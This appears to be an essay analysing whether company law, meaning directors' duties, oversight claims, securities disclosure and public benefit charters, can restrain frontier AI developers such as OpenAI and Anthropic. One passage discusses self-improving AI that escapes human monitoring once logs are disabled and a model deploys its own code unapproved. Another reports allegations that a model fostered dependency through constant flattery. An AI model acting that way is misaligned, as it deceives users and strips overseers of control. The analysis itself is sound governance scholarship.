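# Company Law as a Means of Governing Advanced AI Developers

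## What company law is and what it asks of directors

Company law, which Americans call corporate law, is the set of rules for how people form, own, control and run companies. It determines what a company is for, who chooses the people in charge, what duties those people owe and who can sue them for breaching those duties. Legislators and judges developed most of it around railways, banks and car makers, but it also applies to advanced AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When one of these developers has to choose between releasing a model on schedule and testing it for another month, company law determines who makes that choice and for whose benefit. Lawyers and AI researchers have therefore asked whether it can restrain these developers when caution costs money.

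Most of the relevant law is American, and much of it comes from Delaware, the legal home of a majority of large US companies (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*). British law is a useful comparison because Parliament wrote a broader set of concerns into directors' duties.

### The company, its charter and its board

A company is a legal person. It can own property, sign contracts, hire people and sue in its own name, and it continues to exist when its founders die or sell their shares. To create one in Delaware, someone files a short document called the certificate of incorporation, or charter, with the state. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires the charter to state a purpose, but allows it to say only that the company may engage in any lawful activity, and most charters do this. A typical charter therefore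 contains no promise about safety that anyone could hold the directors to.

Because the company is a separate person, its debts are its own. Shareholders have limited liability, which means that unless the charter provides otherwise, they do not pay what the company owes. Someone who bought $1,000 of shares can lose only that $1,000. Without this protection, few people would put money into a business run by strangers. The protection also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a developer worth $50 billion considers a release with a 99% chance of earning $10 billion and a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of damage. The release is a bad bet for the world as a whole, with an expected gain of $9.9 billion against an expected loss of $20 billion. It is still a good bet for the shareholders, because they can lose at most their $50 billion, which makes their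 expected loss only $0.5 billion. Economists call damage that falls on outsiders an externality, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe AI safety as "one giant negative externality".

Under section 141 of the Delaware Code, a company's board of directors, not its shareholders, manages the business or directs the people who do. The board hires and fires the chief executive and oversees strategy. Shareholders normally have one vote per share. They elect the directors and can usually remove one by majority vote without giving a reason. Some major transactions also need their consent.

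Most of these rules are defaults. A company's charter can create shares with extra votes or no votes. It can let holders of one class of shares elect certain directors, in which case only those holders can remove them without cause. It can even give some of the board's powers to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic have used such clauses to let a nonprofit and a trust, respectively, choose directors whom investors would otherwise choose.

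### Who controls the main developers

Both companies are also public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The other large American developers belong to ordinary companies.

| Developer | Legal form | Legal home | Who controls it | As of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
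| OpenAI (OpenAI Group PBC) | PBC | Delaware | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints every director | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed | Delaware | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders control the vote for the other three | November 2026 |
| Alphabet (Google) | Ordinary listed company | Delaware | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with extra votes | 2025 |
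| Microsoft | Ordinary listed company | Washington State | No controlling shareholder | 2025 |
| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Delaware | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | 2025 |
| xAI, within SpaceX | Ordinary listed company | Texas | Elon Musk | October 2026 |

Control of Anthropic is the hardest to determine. Anthropic (2026) announced that its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after a sale at $83 a share. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the disclosure document it filed before the sale, describes two special kinds of stock, neither with any claim on profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. The other is a single share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic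 After the IPO*, adds that Amazon and Google together own 28% of the stock but have no general vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and reads the documents as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

The power to choose the board also does not necessarily include the power to decide what happens to a particular model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, who would decide on a dangerous release. Frazier had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board.

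OpenAI's arrangement is simpler on paper. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the directors of the business and can replace them at any time. It held 26% of the shares in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's 27% or so, but its control does not depend on that stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, trace it to a special governance share, and note that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still choose the board. (They belong to a coalition that campaigns for closer scrutiny of the company.)

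xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation and gave up that form after about a year. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation, describes it as under "concentrated founder control". Its parent, SpaceX, is a Texas corporation with two classes of common stock (*Form 10-Q*, 2026).

### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Directors handle other people's money, so courts hold them to fiduciary duties, the duties of someone who must act for another's benefit. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's public guide to the subject, describes two. The duty of care requires directors, before they decide, to get the material facts, read them critically and take expert advice where they need it. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders and to keep their own interests out of their decisions.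 It also forbids them to break the law for profit, however large.

These duties add to the requirements of the statute and the charter. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) explains that a Delaware court tests a board's act twice, once for legality and once for whether the directors behaved as fiduciaries should. A company can opt out of the second test only where a Delaware statute permits it.

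Because of the business judgment rule, directors are in practice liable for far less than the wording of their duties suggests. If directors had no conflict of interest, informed themselves and acted in good faith, courts presume that they made a legitimate business decision and will not second-guess whether it was wise. Suppose a board reads the safety team's report on a new model, questions its authors, hears an outside expert and votes to release the model because a rival is about to launch. The model then does serious harm. A shareholder who sues will normally lose unless they prove that most of the directors had a personal interest in the release, that the directors acted in bad faith, or that their preparation was grossly negligent, meaning that it departed drastically from what a careful fiduciary would do.

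People worried about AI sometimes miss that the rule would equally protect a board that held the same model back for six months and lost the market to its rival.

When most of the board has a conflict of interest, directors can lose the protection and generally have to show that the deal was fair to the company. Delaware's legislature relaxed this requirement in 2025, a significant concession to founder-controlled companies. Under the current section 144 of the Delaware Code, most deals between a company and its controlling shareholder are safe from fiduciary claims once a committee of disinterested directors, or a vote of disinterested shareholders, has properly approved them.

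Even a grossly negligent director may pay no damages. Since 1986 Delaware has let companies include an exculpation clause in their charters that excuses directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Perricone, writing for the law firm Mintz, notes that the legislature extended the option to certain officers in August 2022. The clause cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an improper personal benefit, and it does not protect an officer against a claim that belongs to the company itself. It also covers only damages, so a court can still order directors to stop a course of action.

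The State of Delaware explains the clause as a way to encourage good-faith risk-taking that enriches stockholders. That seems sensible for a software company choosing between two products, but less so when outsiders bear most of the downside. Because of the clause, anyone who wants damages from directors over AI safety has to frame the complaint as disloyalty. Claimants usually do this by alleging a breach of the duty of oversight, the part of the duty of loyalty that requires directors to try in good faith to monitor the company's central risks.

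### Who can enforce the duties

Delaware directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. The corporation can sue a director who breaches them, but the board decides whether to sue, and boards rarely sue their own members. Derivative suits address this problem by letting a stockholder bring the corporation's claim on its behalf, usually against its directors. Any damages go to the corporation.

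Such a suit is hard to start. In Delaware, the shareholder must have owned shares when the wrong happened. The shareholder must also first ask the board to sue, or plead specific facts showing that asking would be pointless because at least half of the directors could not judge the claim impartially. An exculpation clause makes it harder to show that directors would be biased. Directors who cannot owe damages for carelessness have little to fear from being accused of it, so the accusation alone is not enough to cast doubt on their impartiality.

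Southgate's *Company law and corporate governance* stresses that directors in the United Kingdom owe their duties to the company, not to shareholders or anyone else. The right to sue therefore also belongs to the company. Shareholders can bring derivative claims, but only with the court's permission, which it must refuse if a director properly promoting the company's success would not pursue the claim.

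Employees, customers and people whom a model might harm cannot use either route unless they own shares. Someone injured by a product may well have a claim against the company under tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, and such claims can be very expensive for the company. Tort law compensates victims for their injuries but does not let them challenge whether the directors did their job.

### What a company is for

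All this leaves directors with wide freedom, and lawyers have argued for about a century over whose interests directors should use it to serve. Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run the company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. The rival view is that they also owe something to other stakeholders, such as employees, customers and the public.

Delaware law favours shareholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein write that when a decision trades safety against profit, the norm there is that financial returns should take priority. The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this norm in 2010, in *eBay v. Newmark*. The founders of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, had adopted a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, and justified it as protecting the site's culture of public service. The court struck down the defence, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation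 may not openly disregard the company's value to its stockholders.

The Craigslist founders lost partly because they were open about their motives. The business judgment rule protects a board that delays a model and explains that a disaster would ruin the company's reputation or lead to crippling lawsuits, and that explanation would often be true. Delaware law therefore seldom forbids caution, but it has no general requirement that boards be cautious for the public's sake, and the shareholders who elect the board mostly want returns.

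British law begins in the same place and adds a list. Section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006*, in force since October 2007, requires a director to do what he or she honestly believes is "most likely to promote the success of the company", and success here means what benefits the members, that is, the shareholders, taken together. In doing so the director must "have regard" to other matters, including:

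- the long-term consequences of a decision
- the interests of employees
- relationships with suppliers, customers and others
- the effect on the community and the environment
- the company's reputation for high standards of conduct
- fairness between shareholders

The government's official notes to the Act, the *Commentary on Individual Duties*, call this "enlightened shareholder value". They warn that lip service to the list is not enough, but they let directors decide in good faith what counts as success. They also rule out liability for a director who skipped a factor if considering it would not have changed the decision. On that reading, directors must consider the community when deciding how to benefit shareholders, but once they have done so honestly, they may put profit first. Some reformers want to rewrite the section because this duty is much weaker than the list first suggests.

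Section 172 makes one exception, for companies whose purposes include something other than their members' benefit. Their directors must pursue those purposes to that extent, so a British company can already commit itself to a mission. *AI and Directors' Duties*, a briefing for boards by the law firm WilmerHale, advises that AI neither creates new duties nor changes existing ones. Since all six groups in the table have American parent companies, section 172 matters here mainly as a model of what a broader duty might look like.

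### Safety policies and direct regulation

Discussions of AI governance often confuse company law with two other things. One is the voluntary safety policy, in which a developer sets out how it will test its models and what would make it withhold one. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which the company wrote and can change. As Stokel-Walker describes it, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

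Company law differs from direct regulation, which sets public rules on what developers must do about AI risks, as the European Union's AI Act does. The state enforces those rules, and they bind a company regardless of its charter or who sits on its board. Company law instead governs the people who decide what the company does, through their powers, their duties and the votes that put them in office, and usually leaves the decision to them.

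The three affect one another. Directors' duty of loyalty includes making a good-faith effort to keep the company within the law, so a new safety statute adds to what they must monitor even if company law stays the same. A developer can also move a promise from its safety policy into its charter, which management cannot change alone. And public officials can negotiate over a company's internal arrangements. For instance, OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general explicitly authorizes a committee of the OpenAI Foundation to halt a model's release.

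### The question and five answers

Can company law restrain the developers of advanced AI, and what would it have to contain to do so? There are roughly five positions.

1. Directors' existing duties already reach AI safety, so the task is to enforce them; *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* goes as far as to argue that company law already is AI law.
2. Developers should write a public purpose into their charters, so that directors have to weigh it against profit.
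3. A charity should control the developer, because a purpose on paper does little while investors choose the board.
4. Legislatures should pass a special company law for AI developers, with duties and governance rules that no developer can waive.
5. Governments should regulate the developers directly, because any rule that works through directors leaves the dangerous decisions in the company's own hands.

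## The case that existing directors' duties already reach AI safety

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, offers the boldest version of the first position. In *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, he argues that company law already regulates AI, a role people assume belongs to governments. He reasons that companies make the decisions that matter most (what to train, how long to test, who gets access), and company law governs how they make them. He names three mechanisms. A company's legal form determines who has authority over safety. The duty of oversight requires directors to pay attention to the company's central risks. Securities law requires companies to describe those risks honestly to investors.

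Gadinis concedes that legal form grants discretion without directing its use, that oversight requires attention but no particular conclusion, and that disclosure requires candour but no particular conduct. The three mechanisms establish "where the fences stand", in his phrase, but not which way a company should go. For direction, he looks to the rules that companies write for themselves, such as Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses of AI, which has handled more than 900 submissions. The claim that "company law is AI law" is therefore about outer limits, and its value depends on how strict those limits are.

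He puts little weight on corporate form by itself, writing in a Fortune commentary (2026) that it "will not save us". That leaves oversight and disclosure. Oversight is the more serious threat to directors, because a breach can cost them their own money.

### How the duty of oversight developed

Judges created this duty case by case. Bubb and Cohen (2026) recount in *Splitting Caremark's Atom* that, until the 1990s, Delaware directors generally had no obligation to look for wrongdoing unless something had made them suspicious.

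That changed with Caremark, a health-care company whose staff had paid doctors for referring patients. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements, and shareholders sued the directors for not preventing it. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen, deciding whether to approve a settlement, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reasonable system for informing them about both legal compliance and business performance. He set a very high bar for liability, requiring "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, and saw no evidence of one at Caremark. Lawyers still call suits alleging such failures Caremark claims.

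The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty ten years later in Stone v. Ritter. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for instance by ignoring red flags. AmSouth had a working system, so the shareholders lost. The court also moved oversight from the duty of care, where Allen had placed it, to the duty of loyalty, so an exculpation clause cannot excuse a breach.

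Few claims that directors had failed to monitor their company were allowed to proceed until Marchand v. Barnhill in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A shareholder sued, alleging that the board had no committee on food safety, did not discuss it regularly and did not require managers to pass food-safety reports up. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Blue Bell had complied with some regulations, and its managers had reported on operations in general, but the court held that neither fact showed that the board had a system for monitoring food safety. It said a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's "central compliance risks", and that food safety was "essential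 and mission critical" for an ice cream maker.

In 2021, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people, the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning and also allowed a claim against Boeing's directors to proceed. No board committee had direct responsibility for airplane safety, and the one that handled risk concentrated on financial risk.

In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers, too, owe a duty of oversight within their own areas. It declined to dismiss a claim against the former head of human resources at McDonald's, whom the company had fired amid allegations of sexual misconduct and a culture that tolerated harassment. Under the ruling, officers must set up information systems in their areas and report red flags upward. The court later dismissed the claims against the directors. The extension to officers probably matters more at an AI developer than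 at a restaurant chain, because the people running research and safety will know about a dangerous result well before the board does.

### The Meta trial

For almost thirty years, no oversight claim seems to have reached trial. The first to do so arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court* reports that pension funds accused Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's two top executives, of leading the company to violate a 2012 Federal Trade Commission order on data sharing, and the board of failing to monitor compliance. Facebook, now Meta, had paid the Commission $5 billion to settle in 2019. The shareholders wanted the defendants to personally reimburse the company $8 billion.

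The trial opened on July 16, 2025. DLA Piper (2025) reported that the parties announced a settlement at the start of the second day. Zuckerberg, who was due to testify a few days later, never took the stand. The settlement was $190 million in cash, and *Case Study*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers Scott+Scott, lists changes to Meta's whistleblower programme, its standards for independent directors and its insider-trading policy. The court approved the deal in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

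The $190 million settlement is large for a kind of claim that usually fails at the first hearing, but it is only about 2% of what the shareholders sought. Because the case settled, no judge ruled on what a board must do to pass the test at trial. Nearly all the law on oversight consists of rulings on whether a complaint may proceed.

### Bad faith, and why the SolarWinds claim failed

Both parts of the Stone test require bad faith, which here means that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Carelessness, even gross negligence, is not enough. Directors seldom put such knowledge in writing, so these cases usually depend on what a court can infer about their state of mind from external evidence, as Shapira (2025) observes in *Conceptualizing Caremark*. A judge may infer that a board did not care if it never arranged to hear about the company's main danger, but that inference is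 much harder if the board heard about the danger regularly and then judged it badly.

Boeing has now had a case on each side of that line. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off one of its jets in mid-air, and shareholders sued again. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case on August 13, 2026. By then the board had an Aerospace Safety Committee and, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026), the court found that the shareholders' own account described a board "attentive to safety". The shareholders had filled 95 pages with warnings taken largely from the board's own reports, and the court thought their theory risked turning thorough reporting into "evidence of disloyalty". They also attacked the board's production targets but, as Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) points out, had not alleged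 that the targets broke any law.

The ruling makes sense if the aim is to get boards to ask for safety reports. It also suggests that an AI developer can protect its directors with a safety committee, regular briefings and good minutes, even if its models turn out to be dangerous.

A second obstacle is that shareholders must identify a law that the company broke. The main case, and the closest to AI because it concerned software, is Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle (2022). In 2020 hackers broke into the system that SolarWinds used to send updates to its customers, and through it reached the networks of thousands of them, including US federal agencies. Shareholders alleged that the board had neglected cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity is mission critical for a company that provides online services, but dismissed the claim. Board committees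 were responsible for cybersecurity, even though the full board had received no briefing on it. The shareholders also could not identify a law that SolarWinds itself had broken, because the hackers had committed the crime. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2023.

The judge did say that one could "envision an extreme hypothetical" in which directors would be liable without a violation of law. Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* suggests that some uses of AI might qualify. That may be so, but Bubb and Cohen reviewed the decisions and found that every surviving claim about a missing reporting system involved compliance with law, and that none had survived on a failure to monitor business risk alone.

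Bubb and Cohen's explanation is that courts treat warnings of business risk differently from warnings of illegality. When a board learns that a strategy may lose money, it can decide to do nothing, because companies exist to take lawful risks. When it learns that the company may be breaking the law, it must respond, though it can choose how. Pollman (2019) had already noticed, in *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience*, that courts draw the line at legal risk, although lawful activity can also do social harm. One odd result is that, according to Bubb and Cohen, the duty does not cover the board inattention that preceded Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023.

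Directors of an AI developer would struggle to argue that model safety is peripheral, since models are about as central to OpenAI or Anthropic as ice cream was to Blue Bell. But a shareholder will usually be unable to point to a law that the company broke. The duty of oversight is therefore strongest where a legislature or regulator has already set a standard, and weakest for new dangers that no legislation covers, including many of those that worry AI researchers most. Misuse by customers raises a further difficulty, because *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*, a post by Sultanian (2026), reports a Delaware decision that directors' oversight duties concern compliance inside the company and not the detection of misconduct by third parties.

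Bubb and Cohen propose changing this by splitting the duty in two. One part, based on the duty of care, would require reasonable systems for monitoring serious operational risks, whether or not any law applied. That would cover a developer's untested model. But companies could keep their exculpation clauses for this part of the duty, so directors who breached it would rarely pay damages.

### The duty not to break the law for profit

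Directors who know that the company is breaking the law face much greater legal risk than directors who failed to find out. The classic statement of this principle comes from a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company, decided after an explosion in one of its mines killed 29 people. Leo Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, wrote that a fiduciary cannot be loyal to a Delaware corporation while knowingly causing it to profit from illegal acts. A claim based on knowing illegality does not require the risk to be central to the business.

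The duty bars directors from breaking a law just because the fine is smaller than the profit. Suppose that a safety statute carries a fine of $1 million and that complying would delay a product worth $500 million (invented figures). A board that wanted only to maximize returns would pay the fine, but Bubb and Cohen argue that this would misread the statute. Legislatures usually forbid conduct, instead of taxing it, when they can describe the right behaviour more reliably than they can measure the harm, so the fine is meant to induce compliance and not to estimate the damage. Delaware law leads to the same outcome, since directors who knowingly choose the fine act in bad faith and can owe damages. Even a modest AI statute could therefore put more pressure on directors than its penalties suggest.

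Brewer v. Turner, a case over a bank's overdraft fees, shows what a shareholder needs for a claim against directors: a legal rule, a written warning and a decision to carry on. According to the National Law Review's summary, the bank's former deputy general counsel wrote to the board that the fees violated federal regulations. The board allegedly looked into the matter but let the fees continue while it sought other revenue to replace them. The Court of Chancery found that this could amount to bad faith.

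Even so, it is hard for shareholders to recover money for a breach of the duty. The Massey shareholders lost their right to sue on the company's behalf when another coal company bought it, and the Court of Chancery dismissed their claims in 2017 without a trial, according to a note by the law firm Paul Weiss on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

Strine later became Delaware's chief justice and has since written about AI. Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, writes that a company's duty to obey the law and treat its stakeholders ethically "comes before pure profit". He advises boards to stop sending every compliance problem to the audit committee, which is busy with the accounts and full of financial experts, and to create a committee for the dangers particular to their industry. He also advises directors to see the important AI systems at work and to keep asking how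 the company makes money from them until they get an answer in plain language. He reminds them of Enron, whose respectable directors apparently did not know that the company was using its own shares to hedge against a fall in their price.

But Strine begins with outside regulation and calls its importance "enduring". He leans towards initially holding companies strictly liable, without proof of fault, for harm done by their AI, and he wants that liability to pass up through subsidiaries until it reaches an owner able to pay. Few people know Delaware law better, and he evidently does not expect directors' duties to be enough on their own.

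### Applying the duty to AI

As of May 14, 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The Boeing ruling that August is probably the best guide to how Delaware's courts would decide such a claim.

Pierluigi Matera, a professor of comparative law, expects the bad-faith standard to stay the same while the evidence changes. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he considers companies that use AI to spot their own compliance problems. If the software misses a danger, the board receives no warning that it could consciously ignore. But the board can still ignore signs that the software is failing, such as a drop in alerts while complaints from outsiders rise. This situation may well arise at AI developers,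 which increasingly use models to monitor other models.

Gadinis thinks ordinary injury suits could supply the missing legal standard. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design features that harmed a teenage user, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. He argues that once a jury has called a design unreasonably dangerous, a board can no longer treat the danger as ordinary business risk. Consumer safety then becomes mission critical, and the duty from Marchand applies. Two papers described on the Oxford Law Blogs (2026) also connect a company's liability to outsiders with the duties of its directors and officers.

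Gadinis's example from an AI developer is Raine v. OpenAI, a suit filed in August 2025 over the design of GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to his summary, the complaint alleges that features such as persistent memory and constant flattery encouraged psychological dependency, and that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more time for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to launch before a competitor. Gadinis sees the same pattern of ignored warnings as in Marchand, and says the suit names officers on the theory from McDonald's.

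These are allegations, and proving them would not by itself make directors liable. An injured user or a bereaved family cannot collect damages for a breach of the McDonald's duty. A shareholder could use the same facts, but would have to persuade a Delaware judge that a negligent design counts as breaking the law in the way that an unsafe ice cream plant does. No court seems to have settled that, and a jury's award of damages looks more like a price for causing harm than a ban on the conduct. The injury suits do put warnings on the record, so after a few verdicts directors can hardly claim they were unaware of the risk.

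Statutes are a better basis for expecting boards to oversee AI safety. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* that the EU's AI Act changes what people can expect of a board, even though it does not regulate boards directly.

The most ambitious use of the duty concerns AI that improves itself. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* deals with systems that make lasting changes to the mechanisms by which they improve, where each round of changes makes the next more effective and humans review little of the process. It argues that a board whose main product depends on such a system needs a reliable way to learn whether people can still control it. Suppose engineers switch off the permanent logs because logging slows the system down, or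 let a model put its own code changes into use without approval. Management and the board then have no records to review. The post concludes that bad faith becomes easier to show, because the failure was a deliberate choice to save money.

That last step is shaky because the business judgment rule protects decisions about how much to spend on monitoring, as it protected SolarWinds's directors. The post acknowledges this and advises company lawyers to present loss of control to the board as a matter of safety and compliance, never as an efficiency project. On this view, a claim is strongest if directors were specifically told that a design would make the system impossible to monitor and approved it anyway. The post concedes that, when it was written, no court had called the controllability of such systems mission critical and nobody had brought a case.

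### What securities law adds

Gadinis's third mechanism differs in that investors sue in their own names, and only over false or misleading statements the company made to them. A company that accurately describes a reckless plan has satisfied securities law.

The registration statement for Anthropic's share sale contained more than 90 pages of risks, including "existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Securities law only required Anthropic to make that warning honestly. The company may go on building the technology, and the warning even helps it, since an investor who bought shares after reading it would struggle to claim to have been misled. In Delaware, however, telling investors that the product could endanger humanity might make it hard for directors to argue later that safety was not a central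 risk.

Gadinis finds that companies' mandatory filings contain much enthusiasm about AI but very little data. Meta wrote only one sentence in its AI risk factor for 2025, saying that its AI initiatives might not succeed. Voluntary documents, such as Microsoft's annual report on responsible AI, are more informative. Chief executives do not personally certify these documents as they do the mandatory annual report, but the rules against fraud still apply.

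Courts have also made vague claims legally safer for companies than precise ones. Tesla called its technology "absurdly safe" and "superhuman", and federal courts treated this as puffery, sales talk that no reasonable investor relies on. Investors did better against General Motors over Cruise, its driverless taxi business. The judge let their claim about the phrase "human out of the loop" proceed because the phrase could be checked, and remote operators had stepped in every four or five miles. The judge dismissed the claims about "fully autonomous" cars. A developer's lawyer will therefore delete specific promises about testing.

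Investors must also prove what a misstatement cost them. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court reversed an order that had let Boeing's investors sue as a class over the door plug, because they had no adequate way to calculate damages for the whole class. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) calls for fuller and more comparable reporting of AI's material effects on a company's operations, customers and results. That would give investors and regulators more information, but the rule would still govern only what companies disclose.

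### Two more weeks of testing

In a hypothetical case, a listed Delaware developer is about to release a model. Its safety team asks for two more weeks to test the model's hacking abilities, and the chief executive refuses because a rival is about to launch. The board learns of the refusal from a routine report and lets the release go ahead. A month later, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital network. Patients die, the developer loses customers and its share price falls by a third.

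On these facts an oversight claim would probably fail, though small changes to them could alter the result. The company had a working reporting system, since the report reached the board. Choosing speed over two weeks of testing is a business judgment if no law required the tests.

| Added fact | Claim | Who could sue | Prospects | What they could win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Oversight | A shareholder, for the company | Poor | Probably nothing |
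| The board had no process for hearing about safety | Oversight: no reporting system | A shareholder, for the company | Fair if a law covers the testing, otherwise poor | Damages, paid to the company |
| A statute required the tests, and the directors knew | Ignored red flag; knowing breach of law | A shareholder, for the company | Good | The company's fines and losses, from the directors personally |
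| The chief executive hid the refusal from the board | Officer's duty of oversight | The company, or a shareholder for it | Fair against the executive, poor against the directors | Damages, paid to the company |
| The company told investors that it had finished the tests | Securities fraud | Investors who bought shares after the statement | Good if the company knew it was false | Their own losses on the shares |

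The patients' families would have to bring an ordinary negligence suit against the company instead.

The shareholder also has to find out what happened. *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that at an earlier stage of the door-plug case the judge held that shareholders must build their complaint from the company records they had obtained by formal request, and could not use documents already produced in a parallel federal case. A heated exchange of messages between the head of safety and the chief executive may never appear in records of that kind, yet such messages can decide a case. Sidley (2026) notes that in Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner, which followed a company's bankruptcy, the Court of Chancery sustained red-flag claims against two officers because of internal communications but dismissed those against the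 directors.

Even a fully successful oversight claim would not compensate most of the harm. The directors would owe what the company lost, such as fines, settlements and legal fees, not what the hospital's patients lost. If the damage exceeded what the company and its insurers could pay, the claim would add only what the directors themselves could afford. The claim would also come only after the release. If the board had taken the same gamble and nothing had gone wrong, the company would have no loss to recover, however bad the odds had been.

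Gadinis proposes a "social business judgment standard" that would cover the refusal itself. Courts would review how a developer makes its safety decisions, much as they already review how a board sells the company. They would expect a written policy with expert input and named decision-makers, senior officers who are accountable for what happens when a model crosses a danger threshold, and audits that go to an independent board committee. The chief executive in the example would need a documented reason for denying the two weeks. Delaware has no such standard today, and even if it adopted one, a chief executive with a respectable reason on file could still release the model on schedule.

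## The case for writing a public purpose into the charter

The duty of oversight protects the company and its stockholders, so it hardly applies to dangers that would not harm the company. Supporters of the public benefit corporation (PBC) want to change directors' goals by requiring them to weigh a purpose named in the charter against profit.

The argument is strongest where caution costs stockholders money. Suppose a developer could earn $5 billion from a model that is an excellent biology tutor but also makes it slightly easier to poison people. Suppose too that nobody could trace a poisoning to the model, so the company would face no lawsuits and lose no customers. If the board of an ordinary Delaware corporation wanted to withhold the model, it would have to claim that this served stockholders in the long run, which would be false. The business judgment rule would probably protect the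 board anyway, but only if the minutes did not reveal its real reason. The board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can withhold the model to prevent poisonings and record that reason.

The form also seems to cost little. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that it could lead some investors to discount Anthropic's stock. Five months later, the shares sold above the expected range, at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Nobody can know what they would have sold for without the public purpose, but it evidently did not deter investors.

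### What the Delaware statute requires

The law specific to this form consists of eight short sections, 361 to 368, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. On matters those sections don't address, a PBC follows the same rules as an ordinary Delaware corporation, including those on boards, votes and derivative suits.

The charter of a Delaware public benefit corporation must name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect (or a reduction of negative effects) on people or interests other than the stockholders. Section 365 requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit when it manages the company. The board must consider all three, but the Code does not set their weights, so the board can give profit nearly all the weight in one decision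 and very little in the next.

Much therefore depends on how the founders word the purpose. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A board could cite that purpose to delay a model, but also to release one quickly, because Anthropic argued in 2023 that its safety research depends on building frontier models and that commercial success pays for them.

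Directors get strong protection for whatever balance they strike. The Code treats them as having met their duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is about as lenient as the business judgment rule, and it also protects directors whether they decide to release a model or delay it. To breach their duties, they would have to do something like resolve to ignore the purpose altogether.

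Directors are also unlikely to pay damages for breaching the balancing duty. In oversight cases, claimants try to get around an exculpation clause by alleging bad faith. Under Section 365, however, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation if the director had no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. Owning stock in the company does not by itself create a conflict. A court could still order the board to reconsider.

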